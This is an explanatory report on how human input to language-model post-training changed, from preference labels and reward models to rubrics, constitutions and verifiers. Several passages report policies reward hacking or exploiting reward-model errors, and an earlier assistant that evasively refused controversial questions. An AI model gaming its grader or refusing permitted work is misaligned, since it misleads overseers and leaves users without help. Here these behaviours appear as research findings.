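# From rating model outputs to writing the graders: how the human role in AI post-training changed

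## What post-training is and where human judgement enters

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, the stage in which a language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of raw text. Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge about the world and about how texts tend to continue, but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and writes working code.

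People have always supplied part of the signal for post-training, but their contribution has changed. Around 2020 to 2022, they mainly compared model outputs and recorded which was better. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known product of that period. Since then, people have put a growing share of their work into writing principles, checklists, answer keys and tests, which software applies to outputs that no person rates.

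Suppose a user gives a base model a news article about a city council's vote to close a bridge, followed by the instruction "Summarise this article in at most 50 words." The model may produce a summary, but it may also produce a second instruction or a string of reader comments, because either could plausibly come next on the web. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that pretraining optimises a model to continue text like its training data, which is a different objective from following instructions.

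### Imitation, then reinforcement

The cheapest way to close the gap is imitation, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning. A person writes a demonstration, an example answer for the model to imitate: here, a good 50-word summary of the bridge article. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that each token of the demonstration becomes more probable. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the demonstration and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, the quantity to maximise is

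$$J_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})\right]$$

Every token in the sum has the same weight. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) criticizes the objective for not distinguishing important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking the other of two synonyms. The objective also pushes the model towards every demonstration, including the poor ones.

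Verma (2026) describes a further limit in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on small-scale training runs. Imitation can teach anything a person can demonstrate, but not what they can only judge. A model that copies its demonstrators perfectly ends up about as good as they are.

Reinforcement learning replaces the example answer with a score. The model in training, called the policy because it chooses outputs, attempts the prompt. A grader, meaning anything automated that scores an attempt, returns a number called the reward. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats with new attempts.

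Whether an output counts as "higher-scoring" depends on what it is compared with. A reward of 0.7 could be good for a hard prompt or poor for an easy one. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same prompt several times and compares each score with the average. If four summaries of the bridge article score 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is 0.45, so the update makes the 0.9 summary more probable and the other three less probable. If all four score the same, the comparison provides no basis for changing their probabilities.

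That is one reason imitation usually comes first. Verma tried to train a small model to use a search tool. Before any imitation, its queries were all malformed, so every attempt failed in the same way and the reward stayed flat. After a short round of imitation on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, so the model could learn from the same reward.

In its common form, the reinforcement objective is

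$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

The policy, rather than a person, now produces the outputs $y$. The term $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and the second term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting too far from a reference model, typically the policy as it stood after imitation. Wang and colleagues show that both methods fit one template, in which a coefficient sets how strongly training adjusts each token's probability. The coefficient is always 1 for imitation and depends on the reward for reinforcement learning.

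The formula leaves open where $r$ comes from, and most of the human contribution to reinforcement learning lies there.

### One summary, four ways to judge it

Suppose the policy writes two summaries of the bridge article. Summary A gives the date of the closure and the reason for it. Summary B reads more smoothly but omits the date.

**A person compares the two.** A rater reads the article and both summaries and picks one. The recorded choice is a preference label. Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected such labels for summaries of Reddit posts. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers told raters to consider essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight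 on the qualities listed first, but said there were no hard rules for trading one quality against another.

The labels were still noisy, and raters agreed with each other only 72% of the time. On comparisons that several people had labelled, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually bought one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. In this arrangement, the person sees both outputs and labels the comparison.

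**A reward model scores a new summary.** Reinforcement learning uses up attempts far faster than people can read them, so developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices. This reward model assigns each output a number, and the gap between two numbers gives the predicted probability that a rater would prefer one output to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

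A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance. Only gaps matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of their human-written summaries.

Now the policy writes summary C. The reward model scores it and the weights move. Nobody reads C. What people made was a stock of labels on *other* summaries, probably of other articles, and the reward model extrapolates from these. The dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released holds 64,832 comparisons, while their main training runs each lasted a million attempts. They kept the drift penalty in the objective partly because a policy that wanders far enough will produce text unlike anything the reward model learned from. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on preference pairs directly.)

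**An LLM judge applies written criteria.** An LLM judge is a language model that a developer has prompted to score outputs, usually against a written standard. The standard may be a constitution, which sets out general principles for any prompt (such as "do not state as fact what the source leaves uncertain"), or a rubric, which lists checkable criteria for one particular prompt. A rubric for the bridge article might award 4 points for stating that the council voted to close the bridge, 3 for the date, 2 for the reason and 1 for neutral wording. A summary that meets every criterion except the date would score 7 out of 10. A person wrote the criteria, or perhaps approved a model's draft of them, but did not see the summary.

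The raters of 2020 also had a list of written criteria, from essence down to style, but they read it alongside the output and used their discretion when criteria conflicted. Now the author of the list has to settle those conflicts in advance, through weights and wording, or leave them to the judge. How much this change matters is one of the main questions in the rest of this report. Grading with rubrics has become common. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a field that has expanded from rewards a program can verify to "semi-verifiable" rewards based on rubrics, where the judge can be wrong and taste plays a part.

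**A program checks a fixed requirement.** The user asked for at most 50 words, and a few lines of code can count them and return 1 or 0. A program that checks an output against a fixed standard in this way is called a verifier. For a mathematics problem, the standard might be an answer key. For code, it is often a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the code and check whether it behaves as required. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also includes checks on form, such as whether a response begins with a required letter. A person wrote the check and any answer key it needs, but again nobody looks at the output being scored.

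Smooth prose doesn't affect a word counter's score, but any answer of the right length gets full marks, even if it ignores the task. Verma argues more generally that a program can be impossible to fool about what it measures and still measure the wrong thing, and reports a run in which the training score held at 0.50 while the share of correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The worst version of this is called reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score from a grader without doing what the grader's designers wanted.

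Verifiers work poorly for summaries, because a word counter can't measure most of what makes a summary good. They work much better for mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, made that kind of training famous. For longer tasks, developers place the policy in an environment, a simulated setting with files, tools or websites. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, give the example of an imitation spreadsheet program in which the model has to build a pivot table and a grader compares the result with a reference solution.

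A developer can combine these graders on one prompt, using a program to count the words and a judge to look for the date. People also still read outputs in training pipelines that have no raters, for instance to find out whether a grader is broken, but they do this to improve the grader, not to score the outputs.

### What to count

Whether human input has grown or shrunk depends on the unit used to measure it. Five units recur in the training reports, and none converts into another at a fixed rate.

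- An *output seen* is one model output that a person has read in order to rate it. Comparing summaries A and B involves two.
- A *ranking task* is one sitting in which a rater orders several outputs to the same prompt.
- A *preference label* records which of two outputs is better. Ranking $K$ outputs settles $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a ranking task with four outputs yields 6 labels and one with nine yields 36.
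- A *criterion* is one checkable statement in a rubric, such as "gives the date of the closure".
- An *episode* is one attempt by the policy at one prompt or task, scored with a reward.

The 36 labels from a nine-way ranking are not independent judgements, because if a rater puts A above B and B above C, the label "A above C" follows without further thought. Label counts can therefore mislead. A dataset of 36,000 labels might come from 1,000 rankings covering 9,000 outputs, or from 36,000 separate comparisons covering up to 72,000 outputs.

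A grader can reuse criteria without limit, so it can apply them far more times than a person writes them. If a person writes ten criteria for one prompt and the policy attempts it 64 times, the grader applies a criterion 640 times across 64 episodes, although the person wrote only ten lines and saw none of the outputs. Principles in a constitution can be reused even more, since they apply to every prompt.

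Episodes are also easy to confuse with prompts. For a chat model, an episode is normally one prompt and one completion; in the summarising work, it ended when the policy produced its end-of-text token. In an environment, one episode can contain a long series of commands and clicks. In both cases, the same prompt can appear in many episodes. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reconstruction of the Stiennon experiment, notes that the training set had only 116,722 posts for a million episodes, and infers that the policy went through the set about eight and a half times. A million episodes therefore did not require a million posts, let alone a million human judgements.

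### What the public record can support

Evidence of how the human role has changed comes from training reports, controlled experiments, documented cases of failed graders, and interviews or journalism about the paid work. Training reports give the best numbers, but they come mostly from developers who release their models' weights, and those developers don't necessarily release their data. According to Lambert, developers of the leading models don't release their training details, and no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, in part because contracts bar release. Experiments can isolate the effect of swapping one kind of human input for another, but results from a small model on a few tasks may not hold for the largest models. Failed graders become known only when somebody notices the failure and publishes it, so the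 known cases can't show how often graders fail. On the paid work, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories, whom they quote by role and not by name, and they describe a market that "remains largely behind closed doors". Their sources include founders with a product to sell, and one founder found it hard to say whether customers used the environments for reinforcement learning or to generate examples for imitation. Lambert adds that some data vendors have claimed customers they never had. The contractors who write the tasks and ratings are even harder to hear from. Confidentiality agreements may be one reason, but neither Lambert nor Barber and Denain document their terms.

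## Training reports on people rating outputs

The technique behind InstructGPT started with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train policies on tasks for which nobody knew how to write a reward, such as scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition often rewards behaviour that meets the definition but doesn't produce a well-scrambled egg.

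A person could instead watch the robot and give the reward directly. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, judged that this would take far too much human time, because deep reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and someone would have had to watch all of it. To make human feedback practical, they had to reduce the amount needed by several orders of magnitude.

### A reward model fitted to two-second clips

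Their solution was to have people teach a reward model, which then scored the policy. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. Software picked pairs of short clips from that behaviour and showed them to a person, who chose the better one, called a tie or answered "can't tell".
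3. A separate training process fitted the reward model to the comparisons so far and passed the updated model back to the first process.

People saw less than 1% of what the policy did, in clips lasting one to two seconds. The team looked for the shortest clips for which response time grew in proportion to clip length, because with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds. The team asked for comparisons because people made them more consistently than they gave numerical scores.

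A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. To turn such records into numbers, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which also underlies the formula given earlier for pairs of summaries. A clip's score is the sum of its predicted rewards $\hat r$ over each moment $t$, where $o_t$ is what the policy observed and $a_t$ is what it did:

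$$\hat P[\text{clip 1 beats clip 2}] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^2,a_t^2)}$$

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the predicted chance that a person picks clip 1 is $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 73%. The chance is the same whenever clip 1's total is 1 higher than clip 2's. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other.

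Training the reward model reduces a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2, so the update moves the scores further when they pick clip 2. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the predicted probability for clip 1 from 73% to 71% and caps all predictions at 95%, however large the gap between the scores.

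With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning from the true reward on simulated robots. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, using 900 comparisons that took them less than an hour. For one Atari run, they estimated that computation cost about $25 and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because labels already cost about as much as computation, they saw diminishing returns in reducing human labelling further.

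### From clips to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Because reading takes longer than watching a two-second clip, raters picked the best of four outputs, to get more information from each reading of the prompt. A small number of labels was enough for simple matters of style. After 5,000 choices, raters preferred the new model's story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was a happy tone and 86% when it was vivid description. Collecting 20,000 choices made no clear difference.

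Training the policy to summarize took 60,000 choices by raters, and it learned to copy. On Reddit posts, 71% of the sentences in its summaries came straight from the source, and on news articles 98% did. Raters still preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news.

The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but hadn't mentioned copying. One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the copied Reddit summaries and 29 of the copied news summaries were accurate, compared with at most 20 from models that paraphrased more. But this doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to good human summaries. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a short account of the same work, reports that the researchers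 themselves found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They suspected that raters were saving time by looking for copied text and choosing the summary that contained it.

If they were right, the reward model had learned accurately from the labels, but the labels were wrong. The agreement figures also suggest a problem with the labels. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, but they agreed with the raters on only 46% of the choices between Reddit summaries. Guessing would give 25%.

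Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the GPT-2 experiments, responded mainly by changing how they managed raters. They trained each rater on comparisons the team had already judged, explained their own choices, held office hours and dismissed the lowest performers. They also paid by the hour rather than per comparison, which removes one reason to rush. On a subset of comparisons, raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Guessing between two options would give 50% agreement, so the improvement over the earlier 46% is smaller than it looks.

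The policies also improved. Raters preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. This took thousands of hours of raters' time and a lot of the researchers' time.

### InstructGPT's rankings

Summarising is one task with a fairly clear goal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to almost anything a customer might type into OpenAI's website for trying out its models, from requests for advertising copy to questions about code. The team hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, after a screening test based partly on how often candidates ranked outputs as the researchers did.

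The contractors' work went into two of the three datasets. The first held about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Contractors wrote most of these prompts themselves, because early customers rarely phrased requests as instructions. The second, used to train the reward model, held about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, each with a contractor's ranking of several outputs. The third, used for reinforcement learning, held about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels, and only the reward model scored the outputs.

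To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues showed a contractor between four and nine responses to one prompt and asked for a ranking. The reward model then learned from every pair in the ranking:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses, and $D$ is the collection of comparisons. In each pair, $y_w$ is the response the contractor ranked higher and $y_l$ is the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to whole responses instead of clips. Without dividing by the number of pairs, a ranking of nine responses (36 pairs) would count six times as much as a ranking of four (6 pairs).

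Each response in a nine-way ranking appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model trained on the same responses repeatedly and overfitted in a single pass, meaning it memorised its examples and performed worse on new ones. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed this and saved computation.

Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. A second group, who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have made the first group unusually like-minded. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The training had evidently captured more than the particular preferences of the first group's 40 people, though the researchers called this check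 preliminary, and both groups came from the same vendors.

A reward model trained on noisy labels will have errors, and reinforcement learning tends to find them. Stiennon and colleagues had measured this by letting policies drift further and further in pursuit of a high score. At first raters liked the summaries more. Then they liked them less, and eventually a higher score from the reward model went with a worse summary. InstructGPT's objective therefore includes a drift penalty too, measured here for a single response against the model that had learned from demonstrations:

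$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the current policy gives to response $y$, and the denominator is the probability that the starting model gave it. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. Suppose that the policy has made each of a response's 200 tokens about 28% more likely than before. Each token then adds 0.25 to the logarithm, for a total of 50, and the penalty comes to 1. The response has to score a full point higher with the reward model to break even, which is the gap that corresponds to a 73% chance of winning a comparison. (The final version of InstructGPT also kept practising next-token prediction on ordinary text, because without it the model got worse at several standard language tests.)

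Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### The criteria raters worked from

These raters had rules to follow, as later graders did. Christiano and colleagues told contractors in 2017 to select the clip "in which better things happen", and spelled out what counted as better for each robot and game. For a robot named Ant, the first priority was standing upright, and speed towards the right was the tie-breaker. On that task, human labels worked better than simulated ones computed from the true reward, apparently because the upright rule guided the policy better than the programmers' bonus for staying upright.

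InstructGPT's contractors had much more to go on. Before ranking a set of responses, they gave each one an overall mark from 1 to 7 and filled in a form of yes/no fields. The fields covered whether the response

- failed to follow the instruction, or met a constraint stated in it
- made something up ("hallucination")
- was inappropriate for a customer assistant
- contained sexual or violent content
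- encouraged violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm, or failed to discourage it
- denigrated a protected class
- gave harmful advice
- expressed an opinion or a moral judgement.

An earlier form asked whether a response was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues replaced that question with narrower ones because it required contractors to speculate about how people would use the text. Anyone who writes rubrics for an LLM judge must also choose between one broad question and several narrow ones that require less judgement.

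The researchers also decided which criteria took priority when they conflicted. For training labels, they told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed the order for the final evaluations, explaining that they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that prioritizing these in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse. Under the evaluation instructions, contractors could rate a more helpful response above a more truthful or harmless one only if it was much more helpful, fell only slightly short on the other criteria, and didn't concern a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, contractors were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

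The instructions for labeling the training data affected the model's behavior. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedged answers to simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. They also acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors', because they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room.

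So having people other than the raters write the criteria isn't new, but the criteria reached the policy differently than in later rubric grading. The reward model's loss used only the rankings, not the yes/no answers. A contractor could notice a small made-up detail in an otherwise excellent response, tick the hallucination box and still rank the response first. The reward model had to learn from thousands of such rankings how much to penalize made-up details, whereas in a weighted rubric someone has to specify the penalty as a number.

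At Anthropic, by contrast, Bai, Jones and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, because they were testing a training technique and didn't want to prescribe what the words meant (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each step. In one set of conversations, they asked for help and picked the better response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which the researchers then used as an example of what to avoid.

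Their reason for relying on people is still a good one. They expected human feedback to have the greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise and automate. By that reasoning, written criteria should replace ratings first where those intuitions are easiest to write down.

### Why labels went stale

As the policy changes in training, it produces more outputs unlike any that people have compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. When Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the start of training, some policies for the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and people gave no later labels that could correct it.

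Ziegler and colleagues tested the same thing with text. They compared a policy that received fresh labels throughout training with one trained only on labels for the original model's outputs. For summaries, raters preferred the policy with fresh labels about two times out of three. For the simpler style tasks, fresh labels made no difference. This fits the explanation, because the more a policy has to change, the more its outputs will differ from the ones labeled at the start. But the evidence comes from few training runs, and the researchers warned that results varied considerably from run to run.

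Continuous labelling was also hard to run. Raters had to return answers within about half an hour, a bug in any component stopped everything, and the reward model might already have learned from a careless rater's answers by the time anyone noticed. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, collecting labels, training, and then collecting more labels on the new policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues worked this way, and the training data for their reward models grew from about 10,800 labels to the full set over several versions. InstructGPT's researchers could have repeated the cycle too, but most of their comparisons were of outputs from models trained only by imitation.

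Anthropic made repeated label collection routine. Bai and colleagues first gathered labels on outputs from their initial models, then on outputs that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and finally on outputs from models newly trained with reinforcement learning, which they replaced roughly once a week. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant well above one trained on the earlier data alone. The later rounds also contained more very high-quality responses, which the early models had seldom produced. Without such examples, a reward model has little data from which to learn the difference between a good answer and an excellent one.

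The same team tested whether a policy was exploiting errors in its reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train the policy. Both models' scores should rise if the policy is really improving, and they did until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were more robust to this.

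Meta, which makes the Llama models, did all this on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), the company's report on its second generation, counts 1,418,091 human comparisons, which arrived in weekly batches. An annotator wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two different versions of the model, and marked the preferred one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The researchers used these grades to widen the gap that the reward model had to put between the two scores:

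$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $m$ is a margin, which was large when the annotator saw a clear difference and small otherwise. With a margin of 1, a score gap of 1 counts as 50% confidence in the chosen response instead of 73%, so training pushes the scores further apart.

Meta said it collected labels every week because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless it is trained on samples from the latest version of the policy. Before each new round of tuning, the team collected comparisons of the newest models' outputs. They trained five successive versions this way, and the reward models were still improving with more data when the project ended.

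Some of those labels were far more useful than others. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched annotators' choices on 80.7% of the test pairs in which they saw a significant difference, but on only 54.7% of the near-ties, which is little better than chance. Annotators also agreed less with one another on close pairs. If models produce more pairs of nearly equal quality as they improve, the reward model will learn less from each new comparison.

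The Llama 2 team also moved people from writing to rating. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after examining 180 examples and finding that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. The effort they saved could go into comparisons. In these reports, the number of comparisons grew from Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 in 2020 to more than twenty times as many in 2023. Any later decline therefore started from a much higher level than InstructGPT's.

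### Preference labels since 2023

Meta was still buying human comparisons a year later. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), post-training went through six rounds, each with new preference annotations. As the model improved, the team asked for more complex prompts in the areas where it still lagged. For some prompts, annotators also edited the better response, which gave a three-way ranking with the edited version at the top. The team trained the reward model on all the labels available at the time, but used only the latest batches when training the policy directly on preference pairs with DPO.

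Documentation gets thinner after Llama 2. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have published about their training, quotes Llama 2 at length on how Meta used its preference labels and then notes "no related information in follow-up work". That is slightly overstated, given what the Llama 3 report discloses, but it is right about the trend.

The share of human preference labels in the training of the leading models in 2025 and 2026 is unknown because, as Lambert points out, their developers don't release the details. The spread of rubrics and verifiers doesn't reveal that share, since a developer can add them and still buy human comparisons. Llama 3's practice in mid-2024 is too old to represent current practice, but it does show that one large developer was still using human comparisons at least two years after the InstructGPT period.

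By 2023 there was already reason to think a model could take over some of the rating. Meta's researchers gave GPT-4 pairs of responses from their own test sets and a one-line request to choose the better answer. On helpfulness, GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the reward model Meta had built for the purpose from its huge set of labels. Even without special training for the task, GPT-4 did better than the outside reward models the team tested on those pairs.

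## Training reports on written principles applied by a model

Meta's researchers only tested GPT-4 as a rater, but a team at Anthropic had trained an assistant on a model's ratings the year before. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmful outputs with labels from a model applying a short list of written principles. The team called the list a constitution, partly to emphasize that every developer chooses some set of principles, even if nobody writes it down.

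They gave four reasons for trying this:

- They wanted models to help people supervise other models, so that a small amount of careful human input could go further. This would matter more if models came to outperform the people checking them.
- Anthropic's earlier assistant had become evasive. It often declined controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could get stuck giving non-answers for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had rewarded this.
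- Nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out what they jointly reward, but anyone can read a short list.
- To change the goal of training, researchers could edit the list instead of collecting new labels.

### Revising answers under a principle

The method starts with an assistant that has been trained only to be helpful and often complies with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. Software then adds an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer. The model writes a critique saying that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The software next instructs the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the model produces one that advises against the hacking. Finally, the software keeps only the request and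 the rewritten answer.

Each principle at this stage was a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the rewrite. The researchers wrote 16 pairs, many of them similar, and the software drew one at random for each round. The model went through four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, producing about 731,000 revisions. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on these revisions. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to other prompts to keep the fine-tuned model useful.

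The critiques were often wrong. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, the model refused and suggested food banks in its first rewrite, but it kept criticizing its answers. Its fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm, and large models did almost as well without critiques. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but that reason is weak if many of them are inaccurate.

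### Choosing between answers under a principle

The revised model next wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate language model picked one, replacing the crowdworkers. This separate model received the conversation, one principle from another set of 16, and the two answers as options A and B. The software then read the probability the model gave to each letter.

For the earlier wifi request, suppose answer A is "I can't answer that", and answer B explains that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and suggests asking for a guest password. Under one of the principles, the model should pick the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". If the model gives probability 0.60 to the letter B and 0.15 to A, with the rest spread over other tokens, dividing each by their sum gives 0.80 for B and 0.20 for A. The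 preference label is then "B, with 80% confidence".

A crowdworker's choice would have recorded only that B won. The difference affects what the reward model learns. With $q$ for the confidence in B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the reward model's scores, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -q\,\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)-(1-q)\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_B-r_A)=q$, so a label of 0.80 moves the scores towards a gap of $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$. If $q$ is 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The team got much better results with graded labels than with labels of 0 or 1.

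They also tried having the model reason in writing before it chose. This improved its judgement but made it commit almost completely to one option, so nearly every label was close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. As a crude fix, the team limited every probability to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at about 0.41.

The remaining steps were standard. A single reward model, trained on both the model's harm labels and people's helpfulness labels, scored the policy's outputs.

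| Input | Supplied by | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Researchers | 16 for revising, 16 for choosing |
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | Crowdworkers | 42,496 |
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | A model | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | Crowdworkers | 135,296 |
| Harm comparisons | A model | 182,831 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | A model | 965,442 |

People therefore stopped supplying harm labels, but they still wrote the principles, the worked examples that showed the model how to apply them, and many of the prompts. They also made every helpfulness comparison, and the assistant that wrote the critiques had learned from human ratings. The team expected that it could do without helpfulness labels too, but left that for later.

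Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison favoured the new assistant, because the researchers told crowdworkers in these tests to prefer a refusal that gave reasons to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The crowdworkers whose labels trained the older assistant had no such instruction. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from stating the goal more clearly, which the researchers could also have done for the earlier crowdworkers.

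With longer training, some policies became preachy or added the same reassurance ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to most answers to hostile prompts. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. With human labels, the same correction might have required new instructions and another round of rating.

Bai and colleagues also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier for developers to release a system whose behaviour people have barely observed.

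### Rules about single features of a response

A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) considered that too loose for a commercial product, because the company needed to settle which requests a model should refuse and in what tone.

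Vague instructions had also caused problems with human annotators. In one of the team's experiments, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to users in other countries.

The researchers broke the policy down into propositions, which are yes/no statements about a response, such as "it contains a short apology", "it states an inability to comply" or "it uses judgmental language". They then wrote rules that sort combinations of these into ideal, less good and unacceptable, depending on the request. Some requests call for a brief refusal. Others, such as questions about methods of self-harm, call for a sympathetic refusal. Still others call for compliance, including many that merely sound dangerous.

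An LLM judge reads each response and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number $\phi_i$ between 0 and 1. A weighted sum of these numbers is then added to the score from an ordinary reward model, $R_{\text{rm}}$, which the team had trained on human comparisons of helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

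Here $p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the response and $w_i$ is the weight on proposition $i$. (The sum also includes the estimated probability that the response belongs to each class, such as "ideal".)

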